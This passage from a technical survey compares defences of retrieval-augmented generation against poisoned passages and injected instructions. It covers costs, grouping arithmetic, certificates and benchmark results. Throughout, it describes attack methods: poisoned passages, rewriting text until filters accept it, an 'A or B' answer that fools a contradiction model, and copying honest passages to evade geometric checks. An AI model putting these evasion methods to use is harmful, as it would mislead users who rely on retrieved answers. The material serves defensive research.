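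A single defended question would benefit much less, because ten short answers are a small batch and reading the model's parameters may still take most of the time. The gain should be larger on a server that handles hundreds of questions at once with the same examples. Hydragen can also share text at two levels. In a test on programming problems, all prompts shared some examples, and the attempts at each problem also shared its description. Sharing at both levels cut the time by a further 55%. RAG prompts could have the same structure, with all calls sharing the examples and the ten isolated calls for each question also sharing that question.

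#### Through an API

API providers charge less for repeated text. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the normal price. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can also reduce the time until the first output token by up to 80%. The repeated text must match exactly and come at the start of the prompt.

For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompt prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens, so the shared text in both earlier examples is too short to be cached. A longer prompt can therefore cost less. Suppose the operator adds examples until s is 1,200 tokens, of which 1,152 are identical in every isolated call, and does the same for the final call. The defence now processes 15,250 input tokens per question instead of 11,950, but once the examples are in the cache, the input costs 2.6 cents instead of 9.6. An undefended system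 with an equally long cached prompt would cost 1.7 cents, so the ratio falls to about 1.5.

That calculation assumes steady traffic. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write text to the cache and keep it for at least 30 minutes, or 2.5 times the normal rate to keep it for at least 12 hours. A busy service can spread this cost over thousands of questions. On a quiet service, the cache may be empty when a question arrives, and ten simultaneous calls can't reuse text that none of them has finished processing. Sending one call first would let the other nine reuse the text it cached, but the user would wait longer.

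Xiang and colleagues also suggest removing the examples by training the model further on the task (fine-tuning). In the illustrative calculation, reducing s from 900 to 100 lowers the input ratio from 4.1 to 1.5 without caching. Fine-tuning is easiest with an open-weight model. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users.

### Using a smaller model for the isolated calls

The isolated calls can use a different model from the one that writes the final answer. Shen and colleagues suggest checking the passages with a smaller, faster model and giving the main model only those that pass. With the long prompt from the earlier example, running every step of such a filter on GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 12 cents per question if no passage is removed. Using GPT-6.2 Sol for the isolated calls reduces this to 4.8 cents, twice the price of undefended RAG.

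Shen and colleagues expect a small model to catch simple injected instructions and plain false statements, but warn that it may miss subtler attacks. They leave testing this trade-off to future work. A weaker model may also misread legitimate passages, which could create false contradictions and remove useful evidence. Using a smaller model may save little time if the main model is already small. In their measurements with ten passages, the isolated calls took 0.16 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.27 seconds with Mistral-7B, so switching to the smaller model would save about a tenth of a second.

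### Defending only suspicious questions

Since most questions are probably not under attack, an operator could run a cheap check first and use the full defence only when the check raises an alarm. If the check costs c, undefended RAG costs u, the defence costs d, and the check flags a share f of questions, the average cost is

c + (1 − f)u + fd.

With u = 2.4 cents and d = 10.4 cents from the long-prompt example, a check that costs 0.1 cents and flags 5% of questions brings the average cost per question to 2.9 cents, about a fifth more than with no defence. Most users would also avoid the longer wait and the loss of accuracy that isolation can cause.

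Existing filters could serve as the check. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), checks for unusual wording and suspicious similarity between texts, and adds little to the running time of ordinary RAG. Its evaluation includes two attacks designed to evade it, in which GPT-4 or human annotators rewrite the malicious passages. An attacker with a copy of the filter could go further and keep rewriting a passage until the filter accepts it.

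An attacker who evades the check faces undefended RAG. In Quan and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, one malicious passage succeeded 36% of the time without a defence and 10% of the time with RobustRAG. If the check caught 90% of such attacks, the overall success rate would be about 13%. If attackers learned to evade it completely, the rate would return to 36%, and the operator would still be paying for the check. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) also objects to single-check defences in general, because they give an adaptive attacker only one thing to study. It cites earlier results in which attacks succeeded 79% to 93% of the time against a defence based on paraphrasing. It proposes checking texts when they enter the database, when the system retrieves them and when the model generates an answer.

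A check that inspects the passages to decide whether to make the isolated calls also invalidates RobustRAG's certificate. The certificate covers every possible malicious text, but texts that don't trigger the check would never be processed in isolation. The operator could instead decide from the user's question alone, for example by defending all medical and financial questions. An attacker who controls only passages can't influence that decision, so the certificate would still apply to the defended questions. The savings would then depend on how many questions are defended rather than on the number of attacks.

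## Do larger or overlapping groups of passages help?

Isolation fails on multi-evidence questions because no call contains all the evidence, so an obvious remedy is to give each call more passages. RobustRAG controls this with the group size ω, which ranges from full isolation at ω = 1 to undefended RAG at ω = k. As ω grows, fewer clean calls remain to outvote a bad one.

Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of group size with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA. With decoding aggregation, reading the passages one at a time lowered benign accuracy by seven points (69% to 62%), and reading them in groups of three removed the whole loss. Certifiable accuracy fell as the groups grew, although some questions still passed certification at ω = 3. The seven points represent only seven questions, and most RealtimeQA questions need just one passage, so this gain is weak evidence that grouping helps with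 multi-evidence questions. The gain may come from one good passage in a group making up for two unhelpful ones.

In keyword aggregation, larger groups can stop the filter from working, a problem that decoding aggregation doesn't have. Ten passages in groups of two produce at most five answers, too few for the filter to remove any keywords at the default α = 0.2, so the attacker's keyword always reaches the final prompt. An operator who enlarges the groups must therefore also raise α. At α = 0.3, five answers give a threshold of 1.5, so a keyword again needs support from two groups.

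### How often two passages share a group

Suppose a question needs passages A and B, and their positions in the ranking are random. Passage A's group has ω − 1 other places, and B is equally likely to be in any of the k − 1 places that A doesn't occupy. If ω divides k, the chance that they share a group is therefore

(ω − 1)/(k − 1).

The table gives the chance for k = 10. Sizes 3 and 4 don't divide 10 evenly, so their figures come from counting the pairs in each group.

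| Group size ω | Groups | Clean groups left by one malicious passage | Chance that A and B share a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 11% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

At ω = 5, one malicious passage leaves one clean group and one corrupted one, so there is no majority. The largest group size that keeps a clean majority is ω = 4, and the two clean groups must still agree. At that size, A and B are still in different groups about 71% of the time. If the question needs three passages, all three share a group only 7% of the time.

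Even when A and B share a group, their answer gets only one vote, the same as the attacker's, as in the Tabei example.

Real rankings aren't random, and RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the ranking. This helps if the search engine ranks related passages together, but hurts if one matches the question much better than the other, as when the passage about Tabei's climb ranks near the top and the one about Miharu near the bottom. An attacker can also separate related passages without writing anything persuasive. With ω = 2, passages at ranks 3 and 4 share a group, but a malicious passage at rank 1 pushes them down to ranks 4 and 5, which belong to different groups.

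### Reusing passages in several groups

If groups can overlap, a system can form every possible pair of passages, so whether A and B are grouped together no longer depends on chance.

Overlapping groups have worked against poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the training set into smaller parts than Levine and Feizi's scheme does, copies each part several times, and combines the copies into overlapping sets. Each classifier still trains on the same amount of data on average, and each sample still reaches the same share of the classifiers. The proof improves because it can account for how the classifiers that a sample reaches already vote. Suppose a poisoned sample reaches two classifiers out of ten, and one of them already votes for the wrong class. The sample can then flip only the other one. Without overlap,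 it could flip one classifier out of five, twice as large a share of the vote.

On three sets of images, this overlap raised the share of certified predictions by up to 3 to 5 percentage points and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. However, a classifier trained on thousands of images rarely depends on two particular ones, whereas the answer to the Tabei question depends on two particular passages.

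Overlapping groups can give an attacker's passage more votes when the correct answer depends on two passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs. Only one pair contains both A and B, which are needed together to answer Miharu, while nine contain the attacker's passage, which is enough by itself to answer Sapporo. If the model answers whenever it can and otherwise abstains, Sapporo gets nine votes and Miharu gets one. With five separate pairs, Sapporo would get only one vote, and Miharu would get one only if A and B were in the same pair. Using all 45 pairs also requires 45 model calls instead of five.

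Overlap doesn't increase the average share of groups that contain both A and B, either. If ten passages are split at random into two separate groups of five, there is a 4/9 chance that one group contains both, so on average 2/9 of the groups do. Ten passages form 252 overlapping subsets of five, and 56 of them, also 2/9, contain both. Using all 252 subsets makes the share 2/9 for every question, whereas with two separate groups it is either half or zero, depending on the split.

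### How *PRA-RAG* chooses its passages

Tan and colleagues avoid the extra calls by comparing passages numerically before the model answers anything. (For long lists, Shen and colleagues also sample overlapping sets, favouring higher-ranked passages.) *PRA-RAG* works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts usually have similar numbers. It proceeds as follows:

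1. It retrieves K passages, slightly more than it needs, and forms every subset of n passages. The defaults are K = 8 and n = 3, which give 56 subsets.
2. It computes an embedding for each passage and joins the embeddings of each subset end to end, in ranking order, so that one long vector represents the subset.
3. It measures the angle between every two of these vectors. Around each subset, it finds the smallest ball that holds more than half of all the subsets (29 of the 56). It selects the subset whose ball is the smallest.
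4. It averages the embeddings of the selected passages, with more weight on those most similar to the question, and gives the model this average as its context.

The smallest ball lies where the subsets are closest together. If most subsets contain only benign passages, and benign passages resemble each other more than they resemble the malicious one, the centre of the ball should be one of those subsets.

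An open-weight model can take the averaged embedding directly as input. For the GPT models, Llama3-8B computes the embeddings and turns the average back into text, so GPT-5-mini never receives the original passages.

### Why a clean majority leaves out most pairs

*PRA-RAG* requires that the subsets without any poisoned passage make up more than half of the total. With ε poisoned passages, the condition is

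C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For K = 8 and n = 3, one poisoned passage leaves C(7, 3) = 35 clean subsets out of 56, so the condition holds. Two leave only C(6, 3) = 20, and it fails. Six of the eight passages are still honest at that point, but most subsets of three include at least one of the other two.

Working with subsets greatly reduces the number of poisoned passages that *PRA-RAG* can tolerate. With ten passages in subsets of three, it can tolerate only one. *RAGSentinel*, the defence by Quan and colleagues, represents each passage by a single vector, and it still has an honest majority when four out of ten passages are poisoned.

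The same arithmetic limits how well the method can handle multi-evidence questions. Of the 56 subsets, only six contain a given pair of passages, because the third member must be one of the remaining six. Larger subsets would contain the pair more often, but the majority condition restricts their size. With one poisoned passage, the share of clean subsets is

C(K − 1, n) / C(K, n) = (K − n)/K,

which exceeds one half only if n is less than K/2. The share of subsets that contain a given pair is

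C(K − 2, n − 2) / C(K, n) = (n/K) · (n − 1)/(K − 1).

If n is less than K/2, the first factor is below one half. The second factor is smaller than the first whenever n is less than K, so their product is below one quarter. This holds for any number of retrieved passages, so retrieving more doesn't help. With two poisoned passages, n must be less than about 0.29K, so fewer than 9% of subsets contain the pair.

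With K = 8 passages, each subset would need n = 6 passages for the pair to appear together in a majority of subsets. A single poisoned passage would then appear in three quarters of them.

*PRA-RAG* might still succeed on such questions, because it ends up using only one subset, and that one might contain the pair. But its selection rule doesn't favour subsets with the pair, and for the Tabei question it probably works against them. Most of the retrieved passages describe Everest, so subsets that include the one about a town in Japan will tend to differ from the others. The rule treats unusual content as a sign of poisoning, but the second fact in a chain often comes from a passage with unusual content.

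### Results on single-hop questions

Tan and colleagues compared *PRA-RAG* with other defences on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with one PoisonedRAG passage among eight. Each cell in the table gives benign accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate, in that order. RAGForensics has a language model judge the retrieved passages in several rounds and discard the suspicious ones.

| Model and defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
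|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 61 / 26 / 46 | 58 / 33 / 18 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG (keywords) | 67 / 66 / 9 | 61 / 66 / 12 |
| Mistral-7B, TrustRAG | 65 / 62 / 3 | 67 / 64 / 8 |
| Mistral-7B, *PRA-RAG* | 60 / 62 / 1 | 57 / 63 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, undefended | 67 / 31 / 45 | 73 / 35 / 33 |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG (keywords) | 48 / 40 / 8 | 59 / 40 / 7 |
| Vicuna-7B, RAGForensics | 60 / 58 / 3 | 68 / 71 / 4 |
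| Vicuna-7B, *PRA-RAG* | 53 / 49 / 1 | 63 / 68 / 1 |

*PRA-RAG* had the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons, but its accuracy was weaker than the paper's claim of the best overall performance suggests. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate on both datasets, with and without an attack, and also on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, *PRA-RAG* was clearly more accurate than RobustRAG but not RAGForensics, and its benign accuracy was 14 and 10 points lower on the two datasets than with no defence.

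The low attack success rates held more widely, never exceeding 6% on these two datasets across six models and four kinds of attack. One attack inserts a text designed to make the model refuse to answer, and another calls the right answer outdated. With GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack was 55% on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO. The paper gives no undefended scores for that model, so the accuracy lost to the defence is unknown.

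Larger subsets helped Mistral-7B but hurt Vicuna-7B. With one poisoned passage among twelve, increasing the subset size from three to five passages raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 52% to 72% but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 51% to 47%. On MS MARCO, Mistral-7B gained 16 points and Vicuna-7B lost 16. A given pair of passages appears together in 15% of subsets of five, compared with 5% of subsets of three, but most questions in these datasets don't need two passages together.

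#### Does the selection keep the poison out?

Tan and colleagues also tested a version that selects passages in the same way but gives the model their full text instead of the averaged embedding. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 9%, and accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 47%. The selection probably let the poisoned passage through sometimes, and in the original version the averaging then weakened its effect, though the model may have arrived at some of the attacker's answers without reading any poisoned text.

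Averaging didn't always improve accuracy. On these datasets, Vicuna-7B was three to four points more accurate under attack with the full text. Averaging could also do more harm on multi-evidence questions, where the model has to track which fact belongs to whom, though none of the experiments isolates that effect.

### What *PRA-RAG*'s guarantee covers

RobustRAG's certificate covers the final answer, while *PRA-RAG* bounds the angle by which an attacker who replaces ε passages can move the centre of the selected ball.

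Let R be a radius large enough that the ball around the original centre still holds a majority of the subsets after any such attack. After the attack, the method selects the smallest ball that holds a majority, so the new ball's radius is at most R. Two majorities of the same collection share at least one member, and that member lies within R of both centres. The centres are therefore at most 2R apart. In practice the method only considers balls centred on one of the subsets. The smallest of these balls may have a radius up to twice the best possible, so the stated bound is 3R.

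To find R, the procedure must allow for every subset the attacker could change, which is 21 subsets when K = 8, n = 3 and one passage is poisoned. The ball must hold 29 subsets after losing those 21, so it must start with 50 of the 56. The ball therefore has to extend almost to the most distant subset, and the bound multiplies that distance by three.

The resulting bounds are loose. Tan and colleagues report average bounds under attack of 0.89 to 2.22 radians (about 51° to 127°) on the two single-hop datasets. Two vectors at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound above 90° doesn't guarantee that the new centre resembles the old one. Even a small angle wouldn't guarantee the same answer, because changing "Everest" to "Fuji" in a passage may barely move its embedding but still change the answer. The theorem also covers only the centre of the ball, not the later steps in which the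 method averages the embeddings and the model writes its response.

Tan and colleagues present the average bound as a reliable indicator of robustness, with lower values accompanying fewer successful attacks, but their own results don't always fit this pattern. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack with the lowest bound (1.21) had the highest success rate of the four, at 4%. Unlike RobustRAG's certificate, the bound requires no reference answer, so an operator could calculate it for a live question.

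#### The assumption about distance

According to the paper's threat model, the guarantee relies solely on the clean majority and holds even when clean and poisoned passages have very similar embeddings. In an appendix, the paper also assumes that most clean subsets lie within some ball and that every subset with a poisoned passage lies outside it by a clear margin. It adds that without this margin, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean selection.

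Both statements can be true if they refer to different guarantees. The majority condition is enough to bound the angle. Concluding that the selected passages are clean also requires the margin, which an attacker can partly control. The attacker can place their text in the middle of the honest cluster by copying an honest passage and changing only the name. A ball around a poisoned subset could then contain a majority of clean subsets.

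Quan and colleagues state the corresponding assumption. *RAGSentinel* passes the question through a separate model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how each passage shifts the model's internal state. It keeps the passages whose shifts agree best, at most half of the total (rounded up), and gives their text to the main model. The proof assumes an honest majority, broad agreement among honest passages and a minimum distance between honest and poisoned ones. Quan and colleagues say that not every false passage will meet the last condition. They argue that asserting a false answer leaves a trace that an attacker can't easily remove without access to the separate model. But that trace is a disagreement with the other passages, and the Miharu passage may look like just as much of an outlier.

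#### Tests outside the guarantee

Some of *PRA-RAG*'s experiments break its majority condition. In one series, four of twenty passages were poisoned, so only 49% of three-passage subsets (560 of 1,140) and 28% of five-passage subsets were clean. The paper reports values for the bound in these cases, although it is undefined because the formula requires a ball that holds more subsets than exist. The defence still kept attack success rates at or below 1% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Since the majority argument doesn't apply, this success must come from how different the poisoned passages looked.

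Those tests also used random samples of 200 to 600 subsets, because checking every subset would have taken too long. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the radius found in a sample probably won't exceed the true one. A safety guarantee needs the opposite assurance, because a radius that is too small understates the possible shift. They acknowledge that they can't prove a limit on this error without further assumptions. In their comparisons, the sampled bounds were typically within 3% of the full calculation.

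## Can passages be checked separately and then read together?

Larger groups let the model combine evidence, but they also put more honest passages in the same prompt as a malicious one. Another compromise is to use isolation only to decide which passages to trust, then put the trusted ones into a single ordinary prompt. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen et al., NeurIPS 2025) works this way. Unlike in keyword aggregation, the model receives whole passages in the final call, so it can use dates, word order and connections between texts.

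### How *ReliabilityRAG* chooses passages

The defence takes six steps:

1. The model answers the question from each of the k passages separately.
2. The system removes every passage whose isolated answer is an abstention.
3. A contradiction model, a small classifier that judges whether one statement entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, compares every pair of remaining answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
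4. The system draws a graph in which each passage is a point. A line joins two passages if the contradiction model gives their answers at least a 50% probability of contradicting each other.
5. It finds the largest set of passages with no line between any two members, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. Search rank breaks ties.
6. The model answers the question again, this time reading the chosen passages together.

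Abstentions don't contradict each other. Without step 2, they would form the largest set if seven of ten passages were irrelevant.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the question about the highest mountain. The fourth is malicious, and the fifth mistakenly gives K2's height as Everest's.

| Rank | Isolated answer | Contradicts the answers at ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mount Everest | 4 |
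| 2 | Everest, in the Himalayas | 4 |
| 3 | Mount Everest, 8,849 metres | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Mount Fuji | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 5 | Mount Everest, 8,611 metres | 3 and 4 |

Two sets of three passages, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, contain no contradiction. Passage 3 ranks above passage 5, so the final call reads passages 1, 2 and 3. If the passage with the wrong height had ranked third, the final call would have read that one instead.

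The system picks the largest set of agreeing passages, and rank matters only in a tie. Four agreeing passages at the bottom of the list therefore beat three at the top. In a tie, the system picks the set with the best-ranked passage that the sets don't share, so {1, 9, 10} beats {2, 3, 4}. It finds the largest set by checking every subset. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which a normal processor can check in milliseconds.

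For short answers, this selection is close to a vote. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares simplified versions of both defences, in which RobustRAG returns the most common isolated answer and *ReliabilityRAG* returns the answer shared by the largest set. If any two different answers count as contradictory, both rules select the same answer, and the two versions made identical predictions on every question. So any advantage of the full *ReliabilityRAG* on such questions probably comes from reading the selected passages together at the end.

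### Accuracy with ten passages

Shen and colleagues tested the defence by placing one malicious passage with an injected instruction at the top or bottom of the list. Each cell gives the score without a defence and then with *ReliabilityRAG*.

| Model and task | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 64 → 70 | 49 → 68 | 12 → 60 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 56.2 → 60 | 40 → 54.8 | 13.6 → 58 |
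| Mistral-7B, biographies | 72.9 → 73.5 | 65.5 → 69.7 | 11.5 → 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 77 → 76 | 49 → 70 | 64 → 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 66.6 → 66 | 31.2 → 59.6 | 41 → 65.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81 → 80.1 | 65.6 → 77.9 | 9.8 → 79 |

Accuracy barely drops when there is no attack. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini lost less than one point, compared with almost 20 under RobustRAG in the same tests. Mistral-7B gained several points on short answers, probably because step 2 removes irrelevant passages that can lead to wrong answers.

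The defence helps less against false facts. With a false passage at rank 1, Mistral-7B answered 56.8% of Natural Questions correctly with the defence and 56.4% without it. Several malicious passages also do more damage than you might expect when correct passages outnumber them. On the version of RealtimeQA in which every passage originally contained the right answer, attacking four of the ten passages reduced accuracy to about 52%, which was still twice RobustRAG's score.

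One experiment raises doubts about how much the contradiction model contributes. Shen and colleagues reversed its verdicts at random. With a 50% chance of reversal, which leaves the verdicts with no information, Mistral-7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under the rank-10 attack, against 12% without a defence and 60% with the verdicts intact. Much of the protection may come from reading fewer passages and preferring high-ranked ones in ties.

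The tests also don't show that higher-ranked passages are less likely to be malicious. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) identifies this as an assumption that distinguishes *ReliabilityRAG* from other defences. The argument for it is that search engines are hard to manipulate, but the ranks in these tests came from the separate re-ranking model, which ordered the passages by relevance to the question. Writing a passage that closely matches a question is much easier than reaching the top of Google. The experiments put the malicious passage at a chosen rank, so they don't measure how hard that rank is to reach.

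### What the theorem promises

The guarantee concerns the selected set. Let m = k − k' be the number of benign passages. Let ε₁ be the highest probability that the contradiction model sees a contradiction between two benign answers, and ε₂ the highest probability that it misses one between a benign and a malicious answer. The theorem requires k' ≤ k/5 and

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

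where μ is a constant between 0 and ½, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The probability that the set contains no malicious passage is then at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows. With a contradiction model that never errs, the set would consist of exactly the benign passages whenever k' is below k/2.

The proof works because a malicious passage can join a set only if the contradiction model misses its conflict with every benign member. If the model misses 20% of such conflicts and the set has five benign members, the chance of the passage joining is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. This calculation is valid only if errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker can undermine that assumption, because wording that hides one conflict may hide all of them.

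The conditions are also harder to meet than "as k grows" suggests, because the contradiction model's false-alarm rate, ε₁, must be lower for longer lists. With μ = ¼, ε₁ must be below about 3% for ten passages, two of them malicious, and below about 0.3% for a hundred passages, twenty of them malicious. For short lists, the proof guarantees little. Its upper bound on the chance that false alarms break up the benign set is e^(−μ(m−1)/6), which is still 63% with μ = ¼ and fifteen passages, three of them malicious.

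Simulation results are more encouraging. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs per setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Malicious passages hardly ever entered a largest set until there were more than about three among ten, or seven among twenty. But the simulations again treat errors as independent, and k counts only relevant passages, whereas most passages in the Natural Questions tests didn't contain the answer verbatim.

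RobustRAG's certificate covers the final answer to a particular test question, whatever the malicious passages contain. The *ReliabilityRAG* theorem gives a probability that the selection is clean, but does not cover what the model then writes. It also assumes a limit on ε₂, even though the attacker's wording affects ε₂.

### Sampling from fifty passages

Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check. Shen and colleagues instead draw 20 samples of two passages each. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it, so the chance falls from about 10% for the first to 0.06% for the fiftieth. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction check then treats the samples as it treated single passages. The next table gives scores under an injected instruction, without and with the defence.

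| Model and task | No attack | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 67 → 72 | 41 → 54 | 20 → 68 | 9 → 72 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 60.8 → 62.8 | 40.4 → 51.6 | 20.6 → 59 | 11.8 → 60 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 69 → 70.9 | 67.9 → 57.5 | 40.7 → 69.7 | 9.6 → 64.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 65.4 → 68.6 | 30.2 → 60.8 | 55.2 → 67.4 | 49.4 → 68.6 |
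| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81.2 → 81.3 | 75.3 → 75.6 | 43.1 → 76.7 | 10 → 78.2 |

The method protects very well against low-ranked attacks, mainly because it rarely draws those passages. It is much weaker against attacks at rank 1, where Mistral-7B's biographies were ten points worse with the defence than without it.

A second theorem covers sampling. If malicious passages hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability 0.9², or 81%. Shen and colleagues calculate that the system then returns a robust answer at least 97.9% of the time. That figure is the chance that at least half of the 20 samples are clean, but a robust answer also requires the selection among them to work. In their RealtimeQA tests with Mistral-7B, the top-ranked passage held almost exactly 10% of the weight, yet when it was malicious it reached the final prompt for 61.4% of questions. Abstentions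 explain part of the gap, because they remove clean but unhelpful samples and so increase the malicious samples' share of those that remain. The malicious passage can also reach the final prompt as part of a sample that still produces the right answer.

Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to fool the contradiction model. The malicious passage asked for an answer of the form "A or B", where A is correct and B is wrong. The contradiction model rarely flags this as contradicting A, so the top-ranked malicious passage now reached the final prompt for 72.4% of questions. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final call usually chose A. A better attack might be harder to detect at that stage.

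### Limits of checking isolated answers

The theorem assumes that a passage has the same effect alone as it does alongside other passages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that seems harmless in isolation and changes the answer only when other passages are present. They consider this impractical for a targeted attack, because the text must produce an answer that diverges from the benign ones, which the contradiction model can detect. This defence is weak, because the contradiction model checks only the answers generated from single passages, and the divergence would first appear in the final answer. RobustRAG with ω = 1 avoids the problem because it never puts two passages in the same prompt.

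They name two other limits. When a question has several valid answers or viewpoints, the filter treats legitimate disagreement as contradiction and keeps one side. They suggest a future system could detect several large consistent sets and present each view, or ask the user what they meant. Long texts are difficult because developers usually train contradiction models on pairs of sentences, while a biography makes many claims at once.

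### A two-hop question

Shen and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions, but the algorithm's behaviour on the Tabei question can be worked out from its steps. A model that follows its instructions abstains on both passage A, which names Tabei, and passage B, which gives Miharu as her birthplace, so step 2 removes them before the joint reading that could have connected them. If an attacker adds the false passage about Sapporo, it is the only passage left in the final prompt.

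The defence may work when passages yield partial answers. Suppose A yields "Junko Tabei" and B yields "Miharu". If the contradiction model classifies these as neutral, the defence keeps both passages and the final call can combine them, with more information than RobustRAG's keywords provide. If the model classifies them as rival answers to the same question, the defence keeps only the higher-ranked passage.

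With the attacker's passage added, "Sapporo" contradicts "Miharu" but perhaps not "Junko Tabei". The sets {A, B} and {A, Sapporo} tie, and rank breaks the tie, which may well favour the attacker on a chain like this. The final call would then include the false passage next to a genuine one about Tabei, which makes the false answer look better supported.

Comparisons can fail in a similar way. If calls given Netflix's revenue return "Netflix" and calls given Google's return "Google", the filter treats the answers as contradictory and removes one company's figures. Counting questions can still succeed. If five passages each describe a different mountain and all five calls return "one", the answers are wrong but agree, so the filter keeps every passage and the final call can count all five mountains.

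Sampling in pairs lets some calls read two passages together, but any given pair is unlikely to be drawn. Shen and colleagues don't calculate how often a pair appears, but it follows from their weights. The top two passages have weights of about 0.1005 and 0.0905, so the probability that a single sample contains both is 2 × 0.1005 × 0.0905, or 1.8%. Over 20 samples, the chance that they appear together at least once is 1 − 0.982²⁰, about 31%. For ranks 1 and 10 it is about 15%, and for ranks 5 and 20 less than 4%. Even when the right pair appears, it is usually in only one sample, whereas a malicious passage at rank 1 appears in about four.

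### Comparing internal states instead of answers

*RAGSentinel*, introduced in the previous section, doesn't ask a model to answer from each passage separately, so it can't lose a passage because the model declined to answer. It measures how each passage shifts a separate model's internal state and keeps the passages whose shifts are most alike, up to half of the total. To compare the shifts, it uses only the dimensions that respond most strongly, shortens unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. A minority of outliers can't move this point far. Each passage's score combines the angle between its shift and the median with the shift's distance from its nearest neighbours.

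Quan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about an honest majority and its separation from the poisoned passages, the selection contains exactly half the passages, rounded up, and all of them are honest. As with *ReliabilityRAG*, the guarantee covers the selection but not the final answer. The table gives benign accuracy without and with the defence, followed by accuracy and attack success rate with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten.

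| Model and dataset | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 71% → 69% | 63% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 82% → 82% | 77% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 73% → 68% | 63% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 78% → 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MS MARCO | 86% → 72% | 71% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 76% → 61% | 60% | 6% |
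| Qwen-2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 69% → 63% | 65% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MS MARCO | 77% → 74% | 73% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 71% → 69% | 64% | 11% |

The attack success rates are very low, but Llama-3.1-8B lost between 7 and 15 points of accuracy when there was no attack, which is too much to call negligible, as Quan and colleagues do. Protection also fades while most passages are still clean. When around four in ten passages were poisoned, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one, presumably because the poisoned passages no longer looked like outliers.

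Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model, and attack success rose only slightly. The default separate model, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed that the operator used it could test passages on their own copy. Quan and colleagues leave attackers with direct access to the model as an open problem.

Keeping only half the passages is a serious restriction when a question needs evidence from more than one. Suppose one of ten passages is malicious, and the filter removes it but keeps only five of the nine honest ones. If it chose those five at random, it would keep both passages of a given pair only 28% of the time. The HotpotQA scores are much better than this would suggest, but many of those questions don't need two passages, and *GRASP* (2026) adds that models have memorised many of the answers.

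### Comparing the sentences themselves

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare what the passages claim. The system splits the passages into sentences and pairs up those from different passages that share enough words. A contradiction model then judges whether the sentences in each pair support or contradict each other. For up to eight of the top-ranked claims, the system also searches for counter-evidence by adding words such as "myth" and "correction" to the claim. Each claim c receives the score

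s(c) = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r,

where n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust value for the type of website and r is its relevance score from retrieval. The system then removes claims until removing another would no longer improve the total score, which rewards support and penalises contradiction.

As a final check, the remaining claims must come from at least two websites, and no more than 98% of the links between them may be contradictions. If they pass, the main model writes its answer from them; otherwise, it answers from memory.

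MIRAGE has no formal guarantee. Eletter and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions with long answers. They used 20 passages and replaced half or all of them with versions that contained false details. The table gives average factuality scores without and with the defence.

| Model | No retrieval | All passages clean | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 → 87.6 | 53.9 → 83.4 | 39.9 → 78.0 |
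| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 → 83.6 | 54.4 → 80.5 | 37.7 → 73.7 |
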